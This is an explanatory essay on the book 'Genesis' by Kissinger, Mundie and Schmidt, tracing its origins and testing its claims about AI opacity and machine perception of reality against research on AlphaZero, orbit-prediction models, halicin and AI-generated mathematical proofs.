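# Craig Mundie, Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt's "Genesis" on AI, reality and the limits of human reason

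## The book, its authors and the earlier writings behind it

*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the American statesman Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt. It was published in November 2024, a year after Kissinger died at the age of 100. The authors write at length about government, war and the economy, but much of the book depends on a claim about knowledge. They argue that AI systems reach correct conclusions in ways people cannot follow, and that a society that comes to rely on such conclusions may lose the habit of asking for reasons.

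That habit comes from the Enlightenment, the European movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries whose thinkers wanted to test received beliefs by reason and evidence instead of accepting them on the authority of a church or a king. Their model was science. A scientist states a hypothesis, works out what should happen if it is true, runs the test and publishes the steps so that anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work.

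Ordinary software fits this picture fairly well, because a person wrote each of its rules. Marc Rotenberg, in *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), describes an old-style chess program that sacrificed its pieces too freely, so its programmers changed a few coefficients and checked the results. The makers of a learned system instead write a training procedure and leave out the rules of good play. The system starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and uses them to produce a move or a sentence. The procedure scores the attempt, shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, and repeats this millions of times. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built in 2017, learned chess this way from the bare rules and games against itself.

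What AlphaZero had at the end was a mass of numbers that played better than any earlier program. An engineer could print out all of them and still be unable to say why the program gave up a bishop on move twenty. This is *opacity*: people can see what goes into a system and what comes out, but cannot follow how the one led to the other. (It is a different thing from secrecy. The makers are in much the same position as everyone else.)

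### How the book came about

Kissinger, who served Presidents Nixon and Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state, had trained in history and philosophy and had no technical background. But he had long worried about new technology. In the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (Czech edition, 2025), his biographer Niall Ferguson points out that Kissinger first became widely known in 1957 with a book on nuclear weapons.

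Kissinger came to AI by accident. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in December 2021, he recalled that he had been trying to avoid a conference lecture on the subject when Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the door and urged him back into the room. Fortune (2023) dates Kissinger's interest to the Bilderberg Conference of 2016, but his own essay of June 2018 places the lecture "three years ago", in 2015. The earlier date fits better, because the speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, and that program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

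Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and executive chairman of Google and its parent company until 2017. He brought contacts as well as technical knowledge. Losey (2025) reports in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, based on an interview with Schmidt, that Schmidt introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei let Kissinger try a model, and Kissinger asked it to design a religion that would spread rapidly today. According to Schmidt, the model's detailed plan made Kissinger grasp the power of the technology.

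Mundie joined Microsoft in 1992, retired in 2014 as its chief research and strategy officer, and sat on advisory councils under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama, according to the biography *Craig Mundie* from his publisher, Hachette Book Group. He also advised Sam Altman in the early years of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

In March 2026, Mundie explained on a podcast how *Genesis* came about (Kaastrup-Larsen, *The AI Revolution That Will Redefine What It Means to Be Human*, 2026). While Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher were finishing their 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, Kissinger asked Mundie to edit it. Mundie did, then told Kissinger that the book helped people see the benefits and risks of AI but did not tell them what to do. The two began discussing Mundie's own ideas, and eventually Kissinger said it was time to write a book together. Schmidt had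 things to add and joined them.

Mundie's complaint is a little unfair to *The Age of AI*. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger listed the book's recommendations: a national group of leading figures to consider the issues, companies that study the implications of their discoveries, and a dialogue between states, above all the United States and China. But the complaint is fair if "what to do" means a proposal about the machines themselves, since all of these recommendations are arrangements for further thought.

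Schmidt, as relayed by Losey, says that Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter in the week before he died on 29 November 2023. Mundie remembers that they completed the book just after Kissinger's death. The text was therefore nearly finished about a year before it went on sale, which is a long time in AI. The title page also credits Eleanor Runde, whom Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had thanked for her research on an earlier essay.

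The book has eight chapters in three parts. The first part contains "Discovery", "The Brain" and "Reality", the second contains "Politics", "Security", "Prosperity" and "Science", and the third contains only "Strategy". The argument about knowledge runs through the first part, "Science" and "Strategy", while the other three chapters cover government, war and the economy. Mundie says that Kissinger's influence shows most in the early parts, where the authors approach the subject through history and philosophy.

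### The idea before *Genesis*

When Mundie first met Kissinger, almost thirty years ago, they talked about personal computers, which Kissinger already thought were the biggest thing since the printing press. He worried about the speed of the change, because the press had taken 300 years to transform European society and he doubted that institutions could adjust to something so much faster.

*How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger's 2018 essay in The Atlantic, also begins its historical argument with the printing press. Printing, he writes, spread a philosophy that already existed and allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine, whereas AI has arrived without a philosophy to guide it. He has three concerns. The first is that AI may produce results nobody intended because it lacks the context to interpret an instruction. His example is Tay, a chatbot designed to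 talk like a 19-year-old girl, whose replies became racist and sexist. The second is that AI may do what people want but change their thinking and values in the process. Go players, he says, used to play partly to learn strategies that might be useful elsewhere in life, whereas the machine plays only to win. The third concern, from which *Genesis* grew, is that AI may reach the intended goal but be unable to explain its reasoning, and that societies may then be unable to interpret the world they live in.

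Kissinger's claim in the essay that AI "establishes its own objectives" is weak, because a Go program has only one objective, which people gave it. A year later, in *The Metamorphosis*, also in The Atlantic (2019), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher drop the claim and state that AI has no independently developed intent or goals. They still say that what AI does can lack an explanation. Some driverless cars, they note, inch forward at a red light as impatient human drivers do, though nothing in the driving rules given to them suggests it. They compare AI to the oracle at Delphi, whose cryptic messages people had to interpret for themselves.

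*The Age of AI* extended the idea from games to science and language. *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article that briefly states the book's case, adds two examples to AlphaZero: GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers discovered by having an AI model search through millions of compounds. Halicin supports the argument better than a board game can, because it is a discovery about the physical world that laboratory work can check. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger stressed that the researchers knew the drug worked but did not know why. The authors also added a bolder thesis, that AI perceives aspects of reality that humans do not.

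Rotenberg saw the book as a retreat. He found none of the alarm of 2018 in the book, and thought a belief in the inevitable advance of AI had replaced it. He seems to be right about the tone, but the underlying worry remained. In the same month as Rotenberg's review, Kissinger was still telling an audience that AI achieves results "for which one does not know how they come about".

The argument took its mature form in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher write that Enlightenment science advanced "with each step testable and teachable", so knowledge and understanding grew together. With AI, they argue, people get answers without knowing the process behind them, so human knowledge can increase while human understanding does not. In 2018 Kissinger had objected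 that the machines could not explain themselves. The 2023 essay adds that without an explanation, people lose the chain of checked steps that gave them grounds to trust science.

The three authors also saw that a fluent answer can be false. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, one title was real but had the wrong date, and the other five were invented. The essay already uses much of the vocabulary of *Genesis*. The authors call ChatGPT "polymathic", meaning expert in many fields, and say that humans are becoming *Homo technicus*. They also fear that people will again obey an authority whose reasons they cannot see.

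### Old diagnosis, newer proposals

Publishers Weekly's review, *Genesis* (2024), called the book "warmed-over" three months before publication. The reviewer objected to scant evidence, a lot of speculation, too little about the known limits of AI, and a recommendation to respect humanity's "moral convictions", which the reviewer considered a vague cop-out. These objections have little to do with repetition. The magazine had also disliked the earlier book, which its review, *The Age of A.I.*, called a "stolid and unimaginative primer". Other reviews were kinder. Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024) found the insights astute "if often oddball", and in DigFin's *Genesis*, the reviewer thought the new book had the imagination the first one lacked.

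"Warmed-over" is a fair description of the argument about knowledge. The idea of the unexplained conclusion dates from 2018, the thesis about reality from 2021, and the gap between knowledge and understanding from 2023. *Genesis* mostly develops these ideas. The polymath, an adjective in the essay, becomes a main idea of the early chapters. In a passage that Kevin Coldiron, the podcast's interviewer, put to Mundie, people no longer work forward from their own questions, and AI instead gives them answers to questions that no human asked.

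The book's proposals differ from those in the 2023 essay, in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wanted to make sure "that machines remain objects". *Genesis* reopens the question of AI's standing, which the essay had treated as settled. In the book, AI is a tool only at first. People then live beside it (coexistence), and later the two change together (coevolution), though the authors warn against attempting this last stage too early. They ask for a definition of dignity, so that people could tell whether an AI might one day deserve a standing equal to theirs. They do not grant it that standing now. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Book review*, quotes a passage in which they say that AI likely has no dignity under their definition and compare it to a literary character.

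The central question of the chapter on strategy is whether humans will become more like the machines or the machines more like humans. The authors regard extreme redesign of the human body as generally undesirable, so they favor the second course and want people to encode an understanding of human nature in AI while that is still possible. In the chapter on security they go further and say that only AI itself can successfully manage some of the risks of AI, which would require people to rely on yet another system they cannot follow. The earlier essays do not contain these ideas.

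*Book review* criticises the book's descriptions of current AI, which is more damaging than the charge of repetition. Its author found them the weakest part of the book and already several years out of date when it was published, and suspected that the delay between writing and publication was the cause. For example, Kissinger and his colleagues expect phases in which machine intelligence will feel eerily similar to that of animals, but the reviewer thought this had already been true for a short time around 2021 or 2022.

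In the foreword, Ferguson credits the book's optimism to the two technologists, who hope that humans will live in symbiosis with their machines and that new wealth will raise living standards for everyone. He credits the warnings, which run through the whole book, to Kissinger, and traces one of them to the 2018 essay. Ferguson himself sympathizes more with the warnings. He recalls that after nuclear fission was discovered in 1938, scientists needed little more than five years to build a bomb, while the first nuclear power station started up only in 1951, and that the world now has about 12,500 warheads and 436 reactors. Balakrishnan (2024), in *Genesis*, quotes Ferguson's warning about destructive uses of AI as if the three authors had written it.

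Ferguson's division has some support. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher admitted in The Atlantic in 2019 that they differed in how optimistic they were. But *Homo technicus*, which Ferguson treats as the technologists' hope, appears in an essay that Kissinger signed but Mundie did not. The book's conclusion is just as hard to divide. Ferguson hears Kissinger in its dark passage about crises that may overwhelm humanity, while Losey links its closing paragraphs, about a new beginning, to the last days of Kissinger's life. The Spectator Australia's reviewer did not find the three authors optimistic at all (*Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, 2025).

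The record better fits a division in which Kissinger contributed the problem and Mundie the proposal. Kissinger had published the worry about unexplained conclusions under his name alone six years before the book. Mundie says he and Amodei arrived at the idea that only AI can keep AI in check when Amodei worked at OpenAI and Mundie was advising Altman. Mundie also told Kissinger that a book about the danger should say what people ought to do.

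## How AI's picture of reality differs from the human one

The most ambitious claim *Genesis* takes from *The Age of AI* is that AI can perceive parts of reality that humans do not. Mundie explained the reasoning on Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast. He argued that machines run far faster than brains, that a single machine can hold every field of knowledge at once, and that a machine can learn without copying people, as a Go program has done. His remaining premise is that machines so far know the physical world mainly through the records humans have made of it, though he expects robots to change this. That reliance on human records sounds more like a reason for machines to see less than people do.

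### Speed

Mundie puts the clock rate of the brain's circuits at about 30 hertz (cycles per second) and that of computer chips in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). His estimate that machines are "10 to the seventh or eighth" times faster is correct as arithmetic, since one gigahertz is about 33 million times 30 hertz and three gigahertz is 100 million times. According to the Kirkus review, Kissinger and colleagues write in the book that the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the human brain. This figure appears to come from the same comparison of clock rates, since 120 million times 30 hertz is 3.6 gigahertz, roughly the clock rate of a good desktop processor.

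A clock rate measures how often a circuit can take a step, not how many circuits step at once. Mundie mentions that the brain is very parallel but leaves this out of his calculation. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each passed on a signal 30 times a second, that would make 3 quadrillion signals a second, about three times the number of arithmetic operations performed per second by one H100, a chip widely used to train AI. The estimate is crude, because a signal between brain cells is not equivalent to a multiplication, but by this estimate the chip's hundred-million-fold advantage disappears.

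Learning also depends on how much the learner gets out of each example. Mundie's claim that AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, tried more games of Go in a few weeks than all humans in history is very unlikely to be true, since the program played about 29 million games in 40 days and tens of millions of people play Go. A human professional becomes very strong after thousands of games, so the program's speed partly made up for how little it learned from each game.

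Mundie also says that the machine does not necessarily learn differently from humans, because its builders modeled it to some degree on the brain. It goes through much the same process, only faster. But speed alone would only give the machine the human picture of the world sooner, so something else must make its picture different.

### Every machine a polymath

Mundie suggests that AI's picture of reality differs from the human one mainly in its breadth. He thinks breakthroughs often come from polymaths because they can combine what they know from different fields. Human polymaths manage a few fields, while a large AI model takes in the records of all of them. The model stores what it learns in scattered pieces and reassembles them when it answers, as Mundie thinks the brain does, so each answer can draw on everything it has learned. Princeton University (2024) reports that its provost, the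 computer scientist Jen Rexford, told Schmidt at a public event that she loved the book's discussion of polymaths and the thought of having one "in your pocket".

Mundie says a team of specialists could not do the same because the effort of communicating grows as the square of the team's size. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty people make 1,225, so a team ten times as large has over 120 times as many conversations to keep up.

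The square law exaggerates a real problem, because actual teams avoid most of this burden. A coordinator who talks to each of the other 49 members needs only 49 conversations, and a scientist who publishes a result writes it up once for thousands of readers. But the coordinator still has to understand all 49 members, and each reader has to find and understand the right papers, so both are limited by how much one person can take in.

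It is less clear that a machine with knowledge of many fields will combine them. In 2023 Mundie told Worth that the greatest power of these machines would be their "polymathic ability to reason in high-dimensional spaces", which means considering a very large number of variables together. The magazine's example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that mapped the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins after decades of slower work by conventional methods. AlphaFold shows that a machine can handle more variables than a person can, but it isn't polymathic, because it deals only with proteins. Mundie went further in the same interview and said that human biology is too complicated for humans and probably always will be, but the success of one program isn't enough to show that.

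### Learning without human examples

The first AlphaGo learned partly from the games of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself, and it found new ways of playing that human players now study for inspiration. Because it never saw people play, it could not have picked up their blind spots by imitating them, as the first AlphaGo might have.

Go gives AlphaGo Zero a complete set of rules and an exact score at the end of every game, neither of which the world provides. AlphaGo Zero is also limited to Go. Language models have some knowledge of every field, but they acquired it from human writing. Developers have narrowed this gap by training language models through trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but those models still begin with human text. Mundie's argument therefore combines the breadth of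 language models with the independence of AlphaGo Zero, a different kind of machine.

Even a machine that learns alone may end up with familiar ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which had learned chess alone. They trained simple formulas, called probes, that used the numbers inside the network to calculate things a chess player would recognize. Many of the probes worked, although nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded human-like play. Many human concepts also became readable at about the stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing quickly. Playing chess well seems to lead both humans and machines to certain concepts.

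That leaves the concepts that humans do not share. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find some of them and teach them to people. Their model case of knowledge that only a machine had is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished both Lee and the commentators. (The example is a little awkward for Mundie, because that version of AlphaGo had studied human games.)

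The researchers first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared how many independent directions of internal activity each set used. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games used more, which hinted that they contained something human games lacked. Next, for positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, they searched for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ is its activity along the worse one. Such a vector represents whatever the better line has more of. They kept a vector only if it held information absent from human games and positions that illustrated it helped another AI program learn.

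In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead brings the queen back to the first rank and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried such puzzles before and after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that their individual scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. Each player had only 36 to 48 puzzles over the whole experiment. The last pair of scores fits six and then seven correct answers out of sixteen, so that player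 may have improved by a single puzzle. Practice could also explain part of all four gains, because each player was compared with their own earlier score.

If the gains are real, AlphaZero had learned things about chess that the best human players did not know, and the players could learn some of them from examples. The players found that the new ideas often combined familiar concepts in ways that went against the usual principles. This is good evidence that humans had missed some knowledge of chess, but no evidence that any knowledge is beyond them. The experiment could hardly have produced such evidence, because the researchers discarded every concept they could not teach to another program.

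### Kant and the human record

*The Age of AI* shifts between these two ideas. In a phrase quoted in Gizmodo's *Thinking, As We Know It, May Cease to Exist*, the book predicts that AI will detect "aspects of reality humans have not detected". On its face this is the weaker claim, since people will detect many things next year that they have not detected yet. But the book also gives a much stronger version of the idea, which comes from Immanuel Kant.

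Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the mind organizes sensory input in space and time and connects it through concepts such as cause and effect. Humans therefore know things only as they appear to a mind with this structure, not as they are in themselves. If Kant is right, a mind with a different structure might know the world differently, and humans might never be able to know some of what it knew.

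Kissinger had long been familiar with these ideas. Losey notes that Kissinger's 1950 undergraduate thesis, which ran to over 400 pages, was on Spengler, Toynbee and Kant. However, the influence Losey finds in *Genesis* comes mostly from Kant's ethics, in the book's discussion of human dignity.

Kant's philosophy doesn't fully support the argument. He accepted that other thinking beings might not perceive the world under the same conditions as humans, but they too would perceive only appearances, shaped by their own minds. A machine's view of the world would therefore be different, but not necessarily deeper. Humans have also extended their own view a good deal without changing the structure of their minds. Nobody can see radio waves, for example, but people built receivers and learned to reason about the signals.

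A machine that learns about the world from human records can still discover things humans missed, because records can contain more than the people who made them noticed. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of Mars, and Johannes Kepler later used those records to work out that the planet moves in an ellipse. Researchers found halicin in a similar way, by having a model search laboratory results for a pattern that chemists had not seen.

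A machine that depends on records cannot find what no instrument detected. The type of record also matters, because a table of planetary positions contains few of its maker's opinions, while a book describes the world in human categories. So the hope of discovering unseen parts of reality is strongest for systems that learn from measurements, such as AlphaFold, and weakest for the language models that Mundie calls polymaths.

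### Orbits without gravity

Planets are a good test of what a machine learns from recorded observations, because the right answer is known. Kepler could predict where a planet would be but couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton explained that the sun and a planet attract each other with a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The same law applies to the moon and a falling stone.

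Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that learns to predict orbits also finds the law that governs them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

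A physicist who knows Newton's law needs very little information to work out the forces in a new system. The researchers therefore trained the model briefly on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and looked for the law that its answers implied. For this they used symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force varied with the sine of *r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law every time.

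The team saw something similar in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip tiles. Networks that had learned from lists of moves usually chose legal ones. When the researchers trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with the wrong tiles but the same legal moves. Apparently it had kept only the information about the board that it needed for the next move.

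The model's picture of reality differs from the human one, but it is worse. The model had far more orbits to learn from than Newton did, yet it missed the law he found. The result also counts against the polymath argument, at least for a model of this size, because a single network learned from millions of cases and failed to unite them under one law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, and the untrained network had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the positions Liu's team could read off the network's internal numbers were only roughly right (an R² of 0.86), and a model that does not represent distances accurately will not find a law about them. Liu's team gave a new model real coordinates instead of bins and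 added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. This model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

The researchers had to shorten the model's memory to get it from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's account of force. Given a long run of past positions, the model fitted a curve to the whole orbit and continued it. Given only the last few positions, it had too little of the curve to fit and came to represent the force instead. A short memory is enough because, under Newton's law, the next position depends only on the current and previous ones if the time steps are small.

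The experiment illustrates Kant's idea on a small scale. The network arrived at two different kinds of physics from the same kind of data, depending on how much of the past it could take in. But humans had already worked out both, and they chose the network's memory length.

### Do models agree with one another?

The planet models were small and performed a single task. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models grow and take on more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design. They reason that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. They also point to similarities between such networks and the brain. If they are right, the most capable AI would have a picture of the world rather like the human one.

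The 2024 paper "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. It also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it found the other pictures that a vision model placed nearest, found the captions that a language model placed nearest to that picture's caption, and counted how many matched. Better language models had more matches with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

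Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a lot. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a formula for the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated models that each pick *k* neighbors from *n* items will overlap by *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors among a thousand items. So 0.16 is well above chance but still very far from a common picture.

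Gröger and colleagues also found that some of the other evidence for convergence was an artifact of model size. On several common measures, wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, measured how much similarity remained, and used that as the zero point. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The models still matched on which things are near each other, but not on how near. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the correction may have removed the overall convergence because of how it treats the best match among many layers. They regard the question as open.

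Agreement between models would not prove that they agree with reality, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. Two models may also agree because both learned from photographs taken by people and captions written by people. Huh and colleagues themselves add that AI researchers often want human-like machines and may be steering them that way. AlphaZero is better evidence in this respect, since it arrived at human concepts without any human games.

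If the hypothesis does hold, the robots that Mundie expects to free machines from the human record might make those machines less alien. More contact with the same world would bring the machines' picture of it closer to the one everybody shares.

### Groundedness

These experiments concern what *Genesis* calls *groundedness*, a reliable relation between a machine's representations and reality. *Genesis* says researchers have lately given it serious attention. The reviewer who found the book's account of current AI several years out of date objected to this passage in particular, writing that it was true in 2022 but that people have since increasingly treated the problem as solved.

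The complaint about the date is fair. OpenAI and Google both introduced models that handled pictures as well as text in 2023, a year before the book came out. Matching words to pictures gives a model a check on its words that text alone does not provide. Later language models are also much more reliable about everyday facts.

The problem is not fully solved, though. Vafa and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can predict almost perfectly without having learned the law behind its predictions. Liu and colleagues' repair worked in a toy world whose laws they already knew, so they could tell when the model had found the right one. Researchers looking for unknown laws can't check a model this way. Current language models can state Newton's law because they were trained on the writings of Newton's successors, which is Mundie's point about human records. In 2026 Mundie still blamed AI's simple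 mistakes on its second-hand knowledge of the world, and he doubted that pictures from many angles could teach a machine as much as living in the world.

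## Trusting conclusions that humans cannot follow

If people cannot tell whether a machine has the right picture of the world, they need some other reason to believe its conclusions. Scientists publish their steps, so others can check a result instead of taking their word for it. An AI system gives only the result, so anyone who accepts it has to trust the machine and the company that built it. Kissinger and colleagues fear that this "information without explanation" could revive an older habit of deferring to authority.

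Mundie went further on Kaastrup-Larsen's podcast, saying that even if the machines tried to explain their insights, "we might not understand", because the explanation could range over too many fields. Somebody may still find an explanation when a machine gives none, but if Mundie is right, there may be no explanation that a human could use.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a similar distinction in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if the person does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person to know all of this. A modern weather simulation is essentially opaque because nobody could live long enough to follow its arithmetic. People still trust its forecasts because they can compare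 earlier ones with the weather that followed.

So people who cannot follow the process behind a result do not always have to take it on trust. They may be able to check it some other way or work out an explanation afterwards.

### Results people can check but do not understand

The antibiotic halicin was one of the main examples in *The Age of AI*. Stokes, Yang, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, tested 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli* and found 120 that stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on these results and had it score about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had already studied as possible drugs. Then they tested 99 of the most promising in the laboratory, and 51 worked. One was halicin, a former candidate for treating diabetes, which also cleared infections in mice. (The search through more than 100 million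 compounds came afterwards and turned up eight other candidates.)

Nobody had to trust the network. Almost half of its picks failed, and the laboratory showed which ones.

Kissinger's remark that the researchers did not know why halicin worked conflates how the drug kills bacteria with how the network identified it. In their 2020 paper, the researchers reported that halicin seems to kill bacteria by disrupting the difference in acidity across the cell membrane, which the cell needs to produce energy. But they could not explain how the network had recognized an antibiotic from its chemical structure. Doctors have often used drugs without knowing even how they work in the body. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971.

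Halicin has not become an approved medicine. Some of the same researchers later worked on making such predictions easier to understand. In *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning*, Wong, Zheng, Valeri and colleagues (2023) had their program identify the part of each molecule responsible for its high score. Chemists could then look for a family of compounds that shared that part.

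Mathematics is a harder test than medicine, because a drug that nobody understands can still cure people, but mathematicians want a proof partly for the ideas in it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give is NP-hard, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast method exists. The next day, Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for years, called the main construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

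Mathematicians could still know the theorem was true, because the proof came with a version in Lean, a computer language for proofs. In Lean, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time, which doesn't require any understanding of what the proof is about.

People do have to check that Lean has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts zero among them and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the roughly 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem of the corresponding paper, though OpenAI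 had never claimed that it did.

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a prediction from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He made the proof with Claude, the company's model, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker checked all of it in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement of the hypothesis and the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

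Understanding the proof will take longer. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof and said he couldn't have produced anything readable. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

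The gap between knowledge and understanding that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher described in 2023 is therefore real. But they praised Enlightenment science for steps that were both "testable and teachable", and the Riemann proof is still testable, though not teachable. Anyone with a large enough computer can test it without trusting Anthropic.

Human understanding still matters. Aaronson argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them in all sorts of new ways, some of practical value. With only a certificate of correctness, they can know that a theorem is true but have little help proving the next one, unless they leave that to the machines too.

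### Results people come to understand

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where the weight of a link might be the length of cable between two towns. The best known method without random choices took time proportional to *n* α(*n*), where *n* is the size of the network and α is a function that grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the α, which nobody had managed to do for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that an AI model generated the main ideas with minimal human input. The three researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it, and they can explain and defend the paper themselves.

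The same thing happened, more publicly, to OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behavior of prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians began posting simpler versions within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford got a particularly elegant one by talking the problem through with OpenAI's model Astra, and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, asks the AI for an overview, tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

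Some machine proofs look fairly familiar once people examine them. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs at least 2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) additions and multiplications, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Ω hides a constant factor, but the bound still eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, because *n*ᵏ is 2^(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) outgrows *k* log *n*. By the next day, Aaronson could sketch how both proofs seemed to work, which was by compressing a computation in a highly nontrivial way and finishing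 with diagonalization, which he calls the oldest trick in the book.

These cases count against Mundie's stronger claim, though they are all from mathematics, where people can break an argument into small pieces. The best evidence is an earlier result, from May 2026, because it has the breadth that Mundie thinks humans will be unable to follow. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, using ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

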